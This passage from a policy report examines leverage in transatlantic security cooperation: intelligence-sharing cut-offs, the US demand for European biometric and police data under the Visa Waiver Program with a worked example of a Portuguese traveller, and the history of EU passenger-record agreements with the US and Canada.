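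In February 2010 the court ordered publication anyway. Foreign Secretary David Miliband stressed that the ruling was narrow (UK Foreign Office, 2010). The judges had accepted that the country that supplies intelligence should control its release, but an American court had already made the substance of these paragraphs public. A White House spokesman was "deeply disappointed". Another official said anonymously that there would be no broad review of intelligence ties because the need for cooperation was greater than ever, according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010).

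Britain still changed its law through the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the kind of disclosure Mohamed had sought when the material came from intelligence agencies. The Act also let judges in other civil cases hear sensitive evidence without the claimant or the claimant's own lawyers present. Ministers had argued that allies needed reassurance. The United States therefore got stronger protection for its secrets without visibly cutting intelligence sharing, and much of the burden fell on people who accuse the agencies of abuse.

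### When the smaller partner withholds

Britain bases intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, and for years it helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs, usually by sending information to a multinational task force in Florida. The US Coast Guard would then stop the boats, seize the drugs and detain the crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. Britain stopped supplying this intelligence because it did not want to be complicit in strikes it considered illegal, according to a CNN report of 11 November, which the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian carried as *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*. The suspension had by then lasted about a month.

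The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report. Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper said that "longstanding intelligence and law enforcement frameworks" were continuing. K24 Digital's *UK denies stopping intelligence sharing on drug traffickers with US* presented this as a denial, but those frameworks could continue even if Britain stopped sharing one kind of intelligence.

Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president ordered law enforcement intelligence units to suspend all dealings with American security agencies for as long as the strikes lasted. Canada's approach preserves more of the exchange than a full suspension does, but it relies on the United States to honour the condition.

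The strikes continued despite this. By early October 2026 the United States had carried out 70 of them and killed at least 235 people, according to an Associated Press report in Jamaica Gleaner's *US military says latest strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean* (2026). Britain also kept working with the US military in other ways. In January 2026 British forces provided surveillance and bases for an American operation to seize a Russian-flagged oil tanker in the North Atlantic. British military personnel also served on US Navy ships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to defence ministry records described in Overton's *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (2026). Britain appears to have stopped one narrow contribution for legal reasons, with little expectation of changing American policy.

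The Dutch case is the vaguest, but it has named sources. In October 2025 the heads of the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with the CIA and NSA, citing human rights and the risk that politicians would misuse intelligence. According to an English summary in the Odessa Journal, they still described relations as excellent and said they decided each case individually. A single event is unlikely to end this caution, since none triggered it.

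| Who cut or threatened | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US against New Zealand | Refusal of a warship, 1985 | Much American signals intelligence | New Zealand's own contributions, some requests to allies | 24 years | American decision to restore ties; the nuclear ban stayed |
| US against Ukraine | Oval Office quarrel, 2025 | Intelligence support, exact scope unclear | Unclear | About a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
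| US against Germany and Britain (threat) | Huawei in 5G networks, 2019–20 | Nothing publicly known | Sharing in general | Not applicable | Both governments later restricted Huawei |
| US against Britain (threat) | Court case over Binyam Mohamed | Nothing publicly known | Sharing in general | Not applicable | No broad review; Britain changed its law in 2013 |
| Britain against the US (reported) | Lethal strikes on boats, 2025 | Intelligence on suspected drug boats | Other military and intelligence work | Since about October 2025 | No public end |
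| Netherlands against the US | Worries about politics and human rights | Some items, case by case | Most cooperation | Since 2025 | No public end |

### Are cut-offs partial and reversible?

Allies are commonly thought to limit and reverse these cuts because both sides lose by them. They do usually limit them: every cut by the United States, Britain or the Netherlands left much of the exchange in place, with the possible exception of the cut to Ukraine, whose scope remains unclear. Mutual loss explains some of that restraint. Faurer wanted to protect a five-nation system that the NSA also used, and Shultz had to consider Australia.

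The evidence that cuts can be reversed is weaker. Only two have clearly ended, Ukraine's after a week and New Zealand's after 24 years. Mutual loss does not explain the difference well, since the United States had much less to lose than Ukraine and yet that cut was the short one. It ended quickly because Ukraine badly needed American support and gave way. New Zealand could manage with less intelligence and refused to give way, while the United States could manage without New Zealand's full cooperation. A cut may therefore last longest when neither side suffers very much. This is a conjecture from two cases, but it gives an ally reason not to be reassured by its ability to survive a cut.

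Secrecy makes all of this hard to test. The public doesn't see a cut that ends after a private apology, or a threat that works at once. The public cases come mostly from open quarrels, leaks and lawsuits, so they are probably not typical. Governments also have reasons to describe them selectively. New Zealand's politicians had long found it useful to appear distant from Washington, and British ministers in 2025 had reason to play down a dispute with their closest ally. In November 2025, even two senior Democrats on the House intelligence committee had to ask the director of national intelligence whether press reports of the British, Colombian and Dutch limits were accurate (Himes and Castro 2025). One of the four new measures against New Zealand in the 1985 Shultz memo is still entirely blacked out.

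Missing evidence could make cuts look larger or smaller than they are. Continuing cooperation is usually more secret than a public quarrel, so cuts look more complete than they are, as in Cronic's account of New Zealand. Officials can also hide a real reduction by insisting that everything is normal. The evidence that close allies rarely stop all sharing is stronger than the evidence on how long a typical cut lasts.

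Allies may remain less dependent on American intelligence even after sharing resumes. In its annual report, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD (2026), called its growing cooperation with other European services a tipping point. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, has been looking for partners abroad who could reduce reliance on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Such efforts are unlikely to replace American collection soon, but they would give these allies a better fallback in the next dispute.

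## Visa-free travel in exchange for biometric data

The US government has strong leverage over members of the Visa Waiver Program because voters in those countries would notice at once if they lost visa-free travel to the United States. By contrast, an intelligence agency can share less intelligence with an ally without the public noticing. The US government regularly reviews whether each country still qualifies for the program, and it can add conditions after a country has joined. The newest condition is that members give it access to their fingerprint and police databases.

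### How a travel benefit became leverage

The US Visa Waiver Program began in the 1980s and now has more than 40 members. Under US law, a country normally qualifies only if American consulates refuse fewer than 3 percent of its citizens' applications for visitor visas. It must also report lost and stolen passports and let Americans visit without a visa. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews each member at least every two years.

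The US government can choose among several penalties. It removed Argentina from the program in 2002, during its economic collapse. In 2023 it kept Hungary in the program but limited Hungarians to travel authorisations valid for one trip within one year, because it doubted the identity checks on some people who had received Hungarian passports. It announced Romania's admission in January 2025 and cancelled it in May, before Romanians could benefit. Because the milder penalties do little harm to the United States, members have good reason to take a threat seriously.

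The conditions have also accumulated. Statewatch (2022) quotes a list by the journalist Matthias Monroy, which begins with biometric passports from 2006 and online registration before travel from 2008. In a 2007 law that followed up on the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, Congress required members to share information on whether their travellers posed a threat. This led to the Preventing and Combating Serious Crime agreements, which cover police data. Lund and Berthélémy (2026), in an analysis for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), say these agreements became a precondition for staying in the program in 2009.

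Under these agreements, countries share fairly little at first. Suppose a detective in Chicago has a fingerprint from a murder scene. The detective's agency sends it to be checked against German police files, and the German system returns "match" or "no match". To learn whose print it is, the Americans must make a further request, and Germany decides under its own law what to provide. DNA profiles are handled in a similar way.

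Members were slow to comply. The US Government Accountability Office found that by January 2011 only 18 of the 36 countries then in the program had met the requirement, and that none had a working technical connection. The United States did not expel the others. A deadline in this program seems to start a period of pressure, and a country that is visibly making progress can probably miss it without being expelled.

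### From suspects to travellers

In February 2022 the US government told members and applicants that they would also need an Enhanced Border Security Partnership (EBSP) with DHS, although Congress had passed no new law requiring one. According to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the United States expects working partnerships by 31 December 2026 and will then assess each country's compliance. Countries that fall short risk losing some or all of their visa-free access, according to Biometric Update's *EU weighs biometric data access deal with US*.

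The older agreements cover suspects in particular investigations, while the new partnerships cover travellers, most of whom are not suspected of anything. A US planning document quoted in Statewatch's *USA seeks bilateral deals* describes the aim as comparing travellers' fingerprints with partners' "criminal, terrorist, and identity records". DHS also wants to screen asylum applicants and people its officers encounter at the border or in immigration procedures, according to a European Parliament research briefing described in Biometric Update's *EU divisions persist over US border biometric data framework*.

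The United States began by approaching governments separately. *Access to biometric data* (2022) reports that at least five had agreed by July 2022, including Britain and Israel, and that three EU countries were said to have signed deals. The claim about Britain is doubtful, because the Home Office later told Computer Weekly that it had received an American request for access to fingerprint records but that no negotiations were under way. The claim about EU countries is better supported, since the draft EU-US agreement acknowledges that "certain EU Member States" already have partnerships.

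### Why the EU wanted to negotiate as one

A government negotiating alone has to consider that its citizens may need visas while their neighbours travel without them. The United States can suspend a single holdout with fairly little loss to itself, and doing so warns the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States loses 1 unit of tourism, trade and goodwill by suspending one country, and that the warning to other members is worth 3 units. The net gain is 2 units. If all 24 EU members of the program refuse together, the United States loses 24 units by suspending them, and far fewer countries are left to warn. States may therefore want to refuse together even if none would refuse alone.

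The EU had faced this problem in early 2008, when the Czech Republic, eager to join the program, signed a memorandum with the United States on its own. Estonia and Latvia soon followed. The European Commission objected that some of the subjects were for the EU as a whole to negotiate. The governments settled on a "twin-track" approach, in which the EU negotiated matters within its powers and each state negotiated the rest.

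The EBSP has a similar two-level design. An EU framework agreement sets common conditions, mainly on data protection, and each member state then concludes a bilateral agreement naming the databases it will open. The framework is not itself a legal basis for any transfer, and bilateral agreements within its scope must meet its conditions. The United States also undertakes to work with the member states concerned to align existing partnerships with the framework.

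National ambassadors asked the European Commission in June 2024 to propose a negotiating mandate. The Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* followed on 23 July 2025, with no press announcement, according to Statewatch's *EU prepares to give US direct access to police and immigration databases*. A leaked document from the talks among governments showed that they had no fundamental objection to American searches of their databases, according to Statewatch's *US searching for “security threats” in European data*. Ministers in the Council gave their approval on 16 December 2025, according to Riehle's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* (2026), and did so "without further debate", according to heise online's *Biometrics Deal*.

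The governments spent almost four years deciding how to respond to the American demand. Talks with the United States then began in January 2026, and the lead negotiators had an agreement in principle by mid-April. The talks were short partly because the EU never used its numbers to contest the demand itself. The Council decision, published on EUR-Lex, treats the new American requirement as the reason for a common framework.

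The framework also lets the United States press states individually. It can ask one country for its police records and another for its immigration files, and it can still suspend any country from the program separately. States may agree to additional kinds of sharing outside the framework. Denmark is excluded because of its opt-out from EU justice policy, and Ireland is excluded unless the EU notifies the United States otherwise, so the common terms would cover 22 of the 24 EU countries in the program. The states have gained a useful shared minimum of protection, but it does less for their bargaining power than a joint refusal would.

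### One traveller under the April 2026 draft

On 1 May 2026, Statewatch published the negotiators' text of the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), dated 16 April. In an invented example, Inês, a 30-year-old Portuguese architect, applies online in 2027 for permission to visit Boston. Lisbon police arrested her at a demonstration in 2019 and released her without charge. Portugal, in this example, has signed a bilateral agreement that covers its police database.

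Under Article 7, American officials may query an applicant only if they have reason to believe that the applicant's visit could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order, and the bilateral agreement caps how many people they can screen. But the acceptable reasons are broad. They include signs of identity fraud, doubts about a passport, false statements in a visa application, "patterns identified", risk assessments, and the mere presence of information about the applicant in American systems.

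Lund and Berthélémy point out that DHS already profiles every traveller with its Automated Targeting System, which combines police and border records, watch lists, airline bookings, commercial data and social media. A post by Inês about the demonstration could therefore contribute to a query. Article 7 forbids arbitrary and unjustified discrimination, but its list of grounds does not include political opinion.

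Inês must also have some link to Portugal, and her citizenship is enough. The officials must be searching their own systems at the same time. Their query contains a reference number, the type of encounter, and her identity details, her fingerprints, or both. People who apply online don't give fingerprints, so a fingerprint search is more likely when she lands in Boston.

Portugal's system replies in near real time. If it finds the traveller, it confirms the match and sends her name, date of birth and photograph where it has them. The Americans get these details automatically, whereas under the serious-crime agreements they would have to request them.

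If the bilateral agreement provides for it, Article 8 then requires the Portuguese authority to assess immediately whether the match relates to a security risk. The authority may consider convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations, including how serious and recent they are. It sends its answer back without delay, or in near real time if Inês is already at the border. The article does not require a person to make this assessment, and there may be no time for human review at a border desk. A well-designed automated system would report no risk from a dropped arrest, but a crude one might flag everybody in the police database.

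After the match, the Americans can request more, such as the arrest report. At this stage, Article 9 does require a person in the Portuguese authority to check the request against the conditions in the bilateral agreement before sending anything. Portugal can also refuse, for instance to protect an investigation or because its own law forbids the transfer. Biometric Update reports that DHS has indicated it may want a person's biographical and passport details, convictions, arrests for serious crimes, and immigration status.

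The United States decides whether Inês may travel. Article 21 forbids significant adverse decisions based on automated processing alone, unless domestic law authorises them and human intervention is possible. The draft does not define a significant adverse decision, and a human might become involved only after Inês is refused. The Commission's 2025 recommendation was stricter and would have prohibited all decisions made without human involvement. If Inês is refused, she can still apply for an ordinary visa and explain the arrest to a consular officer.

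### What happens to her record

Article 12 limits the use of a traveler's data to the purpose of the exchange but counts several other uses as compatible. American authorities may use the data in criminal investigations and proceedings, to prevent an immediate and serious threat, and in administrative cases linked to facts from the travel or border check. Criminal cases need no such link, so police could consult a record that Portugal sent because of a holiday in an investigation unrelated to the trip.

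Data can be passed on more easily inside the United States than outside it. American officials need Portugal's prior consent under Article 14 to pass the record to Canada, much as they would under the third-party rule in intelligence, but they don't need it to pass the record to a sheriff in Texas. Article 13 requires other national authorities to respect the same data protection rules. State and local bodies are not covered in the same way, and the main safeguard is that the federal government should, where appropriate, stop sending data to those that have failed to protect it. The Commission also started out stricter on foreign governments, proposing safeguards that would have barred transfers to them outright, according to TechInformed's *EU-US visa waiver talks put biometric database access before Brussels*.

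The draft sets no maximum storage period. Article 19 leaves each side to set specific periods in its own law and review them periodically, so that it keeps data no longer than "necessary and appropriate". Lund and Berthélémy calculate that DHS could keep data for up to 75 years, even after a traveller has left, so American officials could still look up Inês's dropped arrest when she was 105.

She may never learn of the query, because a general public notice satisfies the duty to inform her. If she finds out, she can ask for her data and for corrections, though officials may withhold sensitive law enforcement information. Article 24 requires effective administrative and judicial remedies, though under the preamble each side chooses the type and need not offer every type in every case. According to Lund and Berthélémy, the US Judicial Redress Act, which lets some foreigners sue over misuse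 of their data, does not apply to these transfers, and American rules on who may bring a case would keep most Europeans out of court even if it did.

The draft does address one of the problems in the Arar case, the false description. If Portugal develops significant doubts about a record it has sent, it must warn the Americans where feasible, and they must correct any information they find inaccurate. But neither duty would apply to an accurate record of a meaningless arrest.

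### Disputes, suspension and exit

A Joint Committee of EU and American representatives would meet at least once a year and decide by consensus. It would receive statistics on queries, matches and response times, and carry out its first full review within three years. If the two sides disagreed about what the agreement means, they would consult each other. Article 28 rules out taking the dispute to any national or international tribunal, so in practice each side would judge its own conduct.

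After a material breach, either side may suspend the agreement in whole or in part. It must first consult for a "reasonable period", which the draft does not define, and the suspension then takes effect 20 days after the other side receives notice. Either side may also terminate the agreement without giving a reason, with effect from the first day of the twelfth month after notice. If the EU gave notice on 15 March 2027, the agreement would end on 1 March 2028. The protections for data already sent would continue after suspension or termination. These terms are much more orderly than those of the UKUSA agreement, which set no minimum notice.

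They apply only to the data, however. No article commits the United States to keep any country in the Visa Waiver Program, so Washington could suspend Portugal's visa-free travel under its own law without breaching the framework or giving twelve months' notice. The EU obtained partial protection against this. Bilateral agreements must provide for suspension when visa-free travel is suspended, so Portugal could stop answering queries if its citizens lost the benefit, but it could not easily recover the data it had already sent. An ally that offers incident reports or testing staff in return for access to AI models would be in a similar position if its duties were in a treaty and its access depended on a licence.

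### What the Commission changed by September

Governments kept negotiating the text after April. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Third revised draft Framework Agreement* (2026) lists a second revision in June, comments on it, and a third revision in early July. In July, some governments still had "substantial concerns" about further use, onward transfers, storage and sensitive data, according to an internal document that Euractiv saw and Biometric Update described.

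On 10 September the Commission formally proposed that the Council sign and conclude the agreement. Cuomo (2026), in *EU–US*, summarises the proposed text, which has two notable changes from the April draft. Officials must now have reason to believe that a traveller may pose a "serious and genuine risk", whereas the draft required only a "genuine" one. The periodic review of storage periods must now happen at least once a year.

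Both changes respond to criticism, and the first may matter in practice. A dropped arrest at a demonstration would be hard to call a serious risk, so Portugal would have better grounds to complain about a query on Inês. But American officials would still make the initial judgement from American data. An annual review is a weak substitute for a maximum period, because the reviewers can decide each year to keep the same period. The two-level structure remained, with data coming from national databases under bilateral agreements.

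### Is the exchange reciprocal?

The arrangement is reciprocal on paper. European border officials could query American databases about Americans travelling to Europe, and the draft calls for similar limits on volume and similar types and quality of information. Monroy doubts that Europe would get much in return. He argued to DW that the United States has no central police database like Germany's, and called the deal "a one-way track".

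That criticism is too strong if it means the United States has little to offer. Its main border database, IDENT, holds up to 320 million identity records of citizens and non-citizens, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Border Surveillance and Biometrics*. The larger weakness is that the other side would be afraid to use its remedy. Article 3 entitles it to withhold information on all EU citizens if the United States cannot share information on Americans as a category. But a government that did so would no longer be supplying the data DHS asked for, and could fail the compliance check that decides whether its people can travel without visas.

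The real trade is data for travel, and the EU has already been reluctant to insist on equal treatment for its travellers. Under the EU's visa reciprocity rule, the Commission can suspend visa-free travel for a foreign country's citizens if that country requires visas from citizens of even one member state and does not stop within two years of a formal notification. In 2014 the United States required visas from Bulgarians, Croatians, Cypriots, Poles and Romanians. The two years ran out in April 2016, and the Commission took no action against American travellers.

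The European Parliament voted in 2017 to demand that the Commission suspend the visa exemption for Americans, and later sued. The Commission argued that a suspension would do more harm than good and that diplomacy was working better. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could choose whether to suspend the exemption. Poland had joined the American visa waiver program in 2019 and Croatia in 2021, which gives the diplomatic approach some support. Bulgarians, Cypriots and Romanians still need visas to visit the United States.

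The Commission may well have been right about the harm. American tourists spend a great deal in Europe, and Washington could have responded by requiring visas from all EU citizens. But American negotiators could also see from the decision that most member states would not give up their own access for the sake of the excluded ones. When the EBSP demand arrived in 2022, only the United States could credibly threaten to suspend visa-free travel.

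Some people whose data would be shared would not get visa-free travel in return. A Brazilian living in Lisbon needs a US visa with or without the agreement, yet American officials could query Portugal's records about her because she lives there. In an open letter to the Council, EDRi (2026) objects to this as unfair treatment of third-country nationals and, in some cases, of EU citizens with a second nationality.

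### The critics and the replies

EDRi and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, have made especially thorough criticisms of the proposed agreement. EDRi wants the Commission to suspend the negotiations until the United States improves its own legal protections, and argues that having no agreement would be better than having this one. The EDPS largely supports a common framework because the alternative is for each country to negotiate alone, but it wants a much narrower one. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the EDPS endorsed the project but leaves out most of the EDPS's conditions.

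| Objection | Raised by | Response in the negotiated text |
|---|---|---|
| The purposes include minor threats | Lund and Berthélémy | Since September, the risk must be "serious and genuine" |
| Automated systems could assess risk with no human check | Lund and Berthélémy | A human must check requests for additional data, though not the first reply |
| Storage has no maximum period | Lund and Berthélémy | Review at least once a year |
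| Categories of further data are too open | EDPS | Each bilateral agreement must specify them |
| Redress in the US is inadequate | Both | Each side must provide effective remedies but chooses which |
| US oversight bodies lack independence | Lund and Berthélémy | The US must use more than one authority with independent functions |

The Commission's general answer is that the safeguards are robust and consistent with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). In a passage quoted by the Atlantic Council, DHS says its biometric sharing program helps with "assessing the eligibility or public security risk" of people who seek an immigration benefit or whom officers encounter at the border. There is a real security case for this, because a border officer who sees only American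 files cannot tell that a traveller has a conviction for violence in Lisbon or has used a second identity there.

That case is strongest for people with serious convictions and weakest for people like Inês. The EDPS noted that national police files can contain arrests and criminal intelligence that no court has reviewed. A bilateral agreement limited to convictions and active terrorism alerts would meet most of the stated American need and remove much of the risk to everyone else. It is uncertain whether states will hold out for such limits, since each will negotiate that part alone.

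The critics have the better argument on redress. EU law requires personal data sent abroad to keep protection essentially equal to what it has at home, and a promise of effective remedies means little if Europeans cannot bring a case in an American court. The EDPS asked for judicial redress regardless of citizenship, and the April text does not clearly provide it. Lund and Berthélémy also object that national data protection authorities could not halt transfers themselves, because the power to suspend belongs to the EU and the United States. Article 4 adds to that problem because, once the agreement's protections are in effect, processing counts as compliant with each side's restrictions on international transfers and needs no further authorisation.

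The two critics disagree about what would happen without a framework. EDRi assumes that refusing it would keep the data in Europe, while the EDPS worries that states would make their own deals. The EDPS seems more realistic, since at least some states already have. EDRi can reply that such deals would also be open to legal challenge, but a challenge takes years and the visa threat is immediate. The EDPS's complaint that the Commission never carried out an in-depth impact assessment is also hard to answer. The EDPS described the framework as potentially the EU's first agreement to share personal and biometric data on a large scale for another country's border and immigration control, and governments agreed to negotiate it without an official estimate of how many people it would affect.

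### Approval under a deadline

The Council must decide whether to sign the agreement, and the European Parliament must consent before the Council can conclude it. Both approvals were still outstanding on 28 September 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026). Each state then needs a bilateral agreement, any national approval that agreement requires, and a technical connection to DHS. Very few states could finish all of this by 31 December if they waited for the framework first.

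The US government will therefore have to choose between suspending visa-free travel for most of Europe and accepting progress as compliance. The history of the serious-crime agreements suggests that it will accept progress, perhaps while singling out a country or two that it considers unhelpful. It can continue to threaten suspension through its regular reviews.

Article 32 of the April draft also allows the EU and the United States to apply the agreement provisionally from the day they sign it, which could be before Parliament has voted. Members would then be deciding whether to stop an exchange already in use, and stopping it could end visa-free travel for most of their voters.

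## Passenger records and the power of courts and parliaments

The European Parliament has faced a similar choice over airline bookings. When its members voted on the American agreement in 2012, the United States had been receiving Europeans' passenger name records (PNR) for nine years. European judges and legislators have intervened repeatedly in agreements on these records since 2004, so there is enough history to assess what they achieved.

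### Airlines caught between two laws

In November 2001 Congress passed a law requiring airlines flying to or from the United States to give American customs officers electronic access to their booking records. An airline that refused risked being fined and losing its landing rights. But European law barred companies from sending personal data to a country without adequate protection, and the European Commission had never found that American customs provided it. An airline that obeyed one law therefore risked breaking the other.

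The Commission raised the conflict in 2002. The United States postponed enforcement but would not waive penalties after 5 March 2003, and several large European airlines then gave American officials access to their systems. The airlines had more to fear from those officials, who could close a profitable route at once, than from European data protection authorities, who were unlikely to act quickly. The Commission had also publicly suggested that the authorities might not need to act. Once the airlines opened their systems, European negotiators were discussing the terms of an exchange that had already begun.

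Airlines have treated a less powerful government differently. Teige (2026) reports in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* that some European carriers believed they had no legal authority to give Iceland their booking data. Iceland's justice ministry has expected data from every airline only since an EU agreement took effect on 1 December 2026.

### Four agreements in eight years

The EU and the United States made four agreements on passenger records between 2004 and 2012. One recurring issue was how American officers got the data. Under the "pull" method, officers search an airline's database themselves, while under the "push" method the airline sends them the data, which gives the airline more control over what the officers see.

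| | 2004 | 2006 (interim) | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fields | 34 | 34 | 19, mostly by merging the old ones | 19 |
| Retention | 3.5 years, plus 8 for records officials had opened | Same, but DHS left later deletion open | 7 years active, 8 dormant | 5 years active, 10 dormant, then anonymous |
| Permitted uses | Terrorism, serious transnational crime, flight from warrants or custody | Same, with easier sharing among US counterterrorism agencies | Same, plus vital interests, criminal proceedings and other legal requirements | Terrorism, transnational crimes carrying at least 3 years in prison, vital interests, court orders, choosing whom to question at the border |
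| Method | Pull until airlines could push | Pull until airlines could push | Push from 2008 for airlines that were ready | Push for all within 2 years, with exceptions |
| Review | Joint, yearly | Joint, regular | Joint, periodic | Joint, after 1 year and then regularly; evaluation after 4 years |
| Ending | 90 days' notice | 30 days' notice; expired by July 2007 | 30 days' notice, or less for security reasons; 7-year term | 120 days' notice; renews every 7 years |

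The 2004 agreement on passenger records benefited airlines most, because they could now comply with American law without breaking European law. The Commission declared that US customs protected the data adequately, relying on a list of American promises known as the undertakings. European negotiators also obtained a much shorter retention period than American officials had first wanted. The European Parliament thought the protection too weak and asked the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion. The Council approved the agreement without waiting for the opinion, and Parliament sued.

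On 30 May 2006 the court annulled both the Commission's decision on adequacy and the Council's approval because neither had a valid legal basis. The Commission had acted under a data protection directive that did not cover public security or criminal law, and the Council had used its power to regulate the EU's internal market. The judges reasoned that although airlines collected the data to sell tickets, they transferred it to the United States for security purposes. Having annulled both decisions on these grounds, the court did not rule on Parliament's privacy arguments. It kept the adequacy decision in effect until 30 September so that the transfers would not stop suddenly.

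The governments could therefore correct the fault by choosing another legal basis, without adding any protection. They chose the EU's rules on police and judicial cooperation, which let them conclude such an agreement without Parliament's consent. Although Parliament had won its case, it now had even less influence over the replacement. The United States gained most from the interim agreement of October 2006. The agreement kept the same 34 fields and the same undertakings, but in an accompanying letter DHS interpreted the undertakings in a way that let it share the records more freely with other American agencies.

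The United States gained again in 2007. The maximum time it could keep records rose to fifteen years, and most of the protections were in another DHS letter, outside the agreement. Europeans got a firmer date for the push method and access to some administrative remedies under American privacy rules.

Parliament gained power in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty made its consent necessary for agreements of this kind. The 2007 agreement was still provisional, so it also needed a vote. In February 2010 members rejected a separate agreement on bank data, and in May they postponed the vote on passenger records and asked for new terms. Chesney, in *EU Efforts to Limit Data-Sharing Regarding Air Passengers*, doubted that hard American bargaining would be enough now that Parliament had more power within the EU.

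The resulting agreement, published by the European Union (2012), is more protective in several ways. DHS must mask names and contact details after six months. Once a record is in the dormant database, officials can restore the passenger's identity only for an identifiable case, threat or risk. For ordinary transnational crimes, they can do so only during the first five dormant years, so a record can be used in such cases for about ten years in all. European police can request records and DHS's analysis of them. The safeguards are also written into the agreement itself, so DHS cannot reinterpret them by letter as easily.

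DHS still receives records on every passenger and can keep them for fifteen years in terrorism cases. Under Article 13, passengers may seek redress in American courts, but Article 21 provides that the agreement creates no rights under American law. A passenger must therefore sue under an existing American statute.

Parliament consented to the agreement on 19 April 2012, and the Council concluded it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Council adopts new EU-US agreement on Passenger Name Records (PNR)* (2012). Sophie in 't Veld, the member responsible for the file, had recommended rejection. She said afterwards that the United States had threatened to suspend visa-free travel if Parliament refused. If so, American negotiators were already using visa-free travel as leverage, as they later did to support their demand for biometric data.

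### What the court required of Canada

Canada and the EU signed their own draft agreement in June 2014. This time Parliament asked for the court's opinion before voting, and the Council could not conclude the agreement without Parliament's consent. Under the EU treaties, an agreement that the court finds incompatible with EU law cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties. The court issued Opinion 1/15 on 26 July 2017.

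They applied the EU's requirement of essentially equal protection for data sent abroad, a test known as essential equivalence, which the court had used in 2015 in a case about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The other country can use different legal methods as long as they work in practice. (Lund and Berthélémy apply the same test to the new biometric agreement and conclude that it fails.)

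The court reasoned that bookings can reveal a person's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet and health, so sending them to a government interferes with privacy even if nobody misuses them. Fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify the interference, but only as far as strictly necessary and under clear rules. The court accepted checks on every passenger before arrival, because officials cannot know in advance who presents a risk. But it found that keeping every record for five years was not strictly necessary, because a passenger who has cleared the border checks and gone home without arousing suspicion no longer has even an indirect connection to the threat.

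The judges also objected to vague data fields, such as one for "general remarks", and to vague permitted uses. They rejected the transfer of sensitive data, which could include a request for a kosher meal or a wheelchair. They wanted a court or an independent body to approve most uses of a record after the border check, and passengers to be notified of such uses. Canada would also need independent oversight and stricter limits on passing data to other countries.

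The court thus accepted the collection of data on everyone, which was the main thing critics of mass surveillance opposed, and put most of its limits on what happened to the data afterwards. But European negotiators could now say truthfully that no agreement was possible without these limits.

### The new Canadian agreement

The renegotiated text (European Union, 2025) follows most of the opinion closely. The 2012 American agreement, which predates the opinion, has much weaker rules on the same points.

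| Issue | Renegotiated Canadian agreement | 2012 American agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Records after departure | Canada may keep them only if objective evidence suggests a link to terrorism or serious crime, and normally for no more than 5 years | DHS may keep all of them for up to 15 years |
| Sensitive data | Canada must delete it and may not use it | DHS masks it, may use it when a life is at risk, and normally deletes it within 30 days |
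| Later use of a record | A court or independent body must usually approve | No independent approval |
| Sharing with other countries | Normally only those with a comparable EU agreement or an EU finding of adequate protection | Those that promise comparable protection, with an exception for emergencies |
| Notice to passengers | Individual written notice after later use, where feasible | General public notices |
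| Oversight | At least one independent public authority | DHS privacy officers, plus the department's inspector general, Congress or its audit office |

Suppose a woman flies from Madrid in March 2027 for a week's holiday. If she goes to New York, DHS masks her name around September 2027, moves the record to the dormant database in 2032 and makes it anonymous in 2042. If she goes to Toronto and the Canadian agreement is in force, Canada masks her name within 30 days and must delete the record once she has left, unless it has evidence of a relevant link.

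Canada still has some discretion. Unless it can readily determine when a visitor left, it can treat her as present for the longest stay the law allows, so it may keep her record for months after a short holiday. The evidence for keeping a record longer need only suggest that the record "might make an effective contribution" to fighting terrorism or serious crime. In urgent cases, officials can use a record without independent approval.

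The European Union (2007) agreement with the United States, the 2012 agreement and the new Canadian agreement each contain a clause denying that they set a precedent. Negotiators still reused much of the earlier material. The 19 data fields in the Canadian agreement closely match those in the American list, except that it omits "general remarks" and specifies whose contact details are covered.

Progress since the opinion has been slow. Negotiators finished in November 2023, and the two sides signed in October 2024, according to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*. The European Parliament consented by 521 votes to 90 in March 2025. Wahl (2025) explains in *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement* that the EU completed its part in April, leaving Canada to ratify.

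In the spring of 2026 Canada's border agency, CBSA, was still drafting the regulations it needed for that, including time limits for storing and masking records. CBSA's *Forward Regulatory Plan* describes continuing consultations with airlines and the privacy commissioner. The agency plans to repeal the Government of Canada's *Protection of Passenger Information Regulations* (2005), but they were still in force in June 2026. Nearly nine years after the court's opinion, passengers therefore did not yet have the protections it required. Canada kept receiving the data in the meantime. A 2005 agreement depended on a Commission decision that expired in 2009, and transfers have since relied on Canada's own assurances.

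### What the joint reviewers could inspect

The EU sends teams to examine how DHS uses the data under the American agreement, which no court supervises. Teams reviewed the earlier agreements in 2005 and 2010 and the current one in 2013 and 2015. A broader evaluation, due four years after the current agreement took effect in July 2012, did not begin until 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) describes the evaluation in detail.

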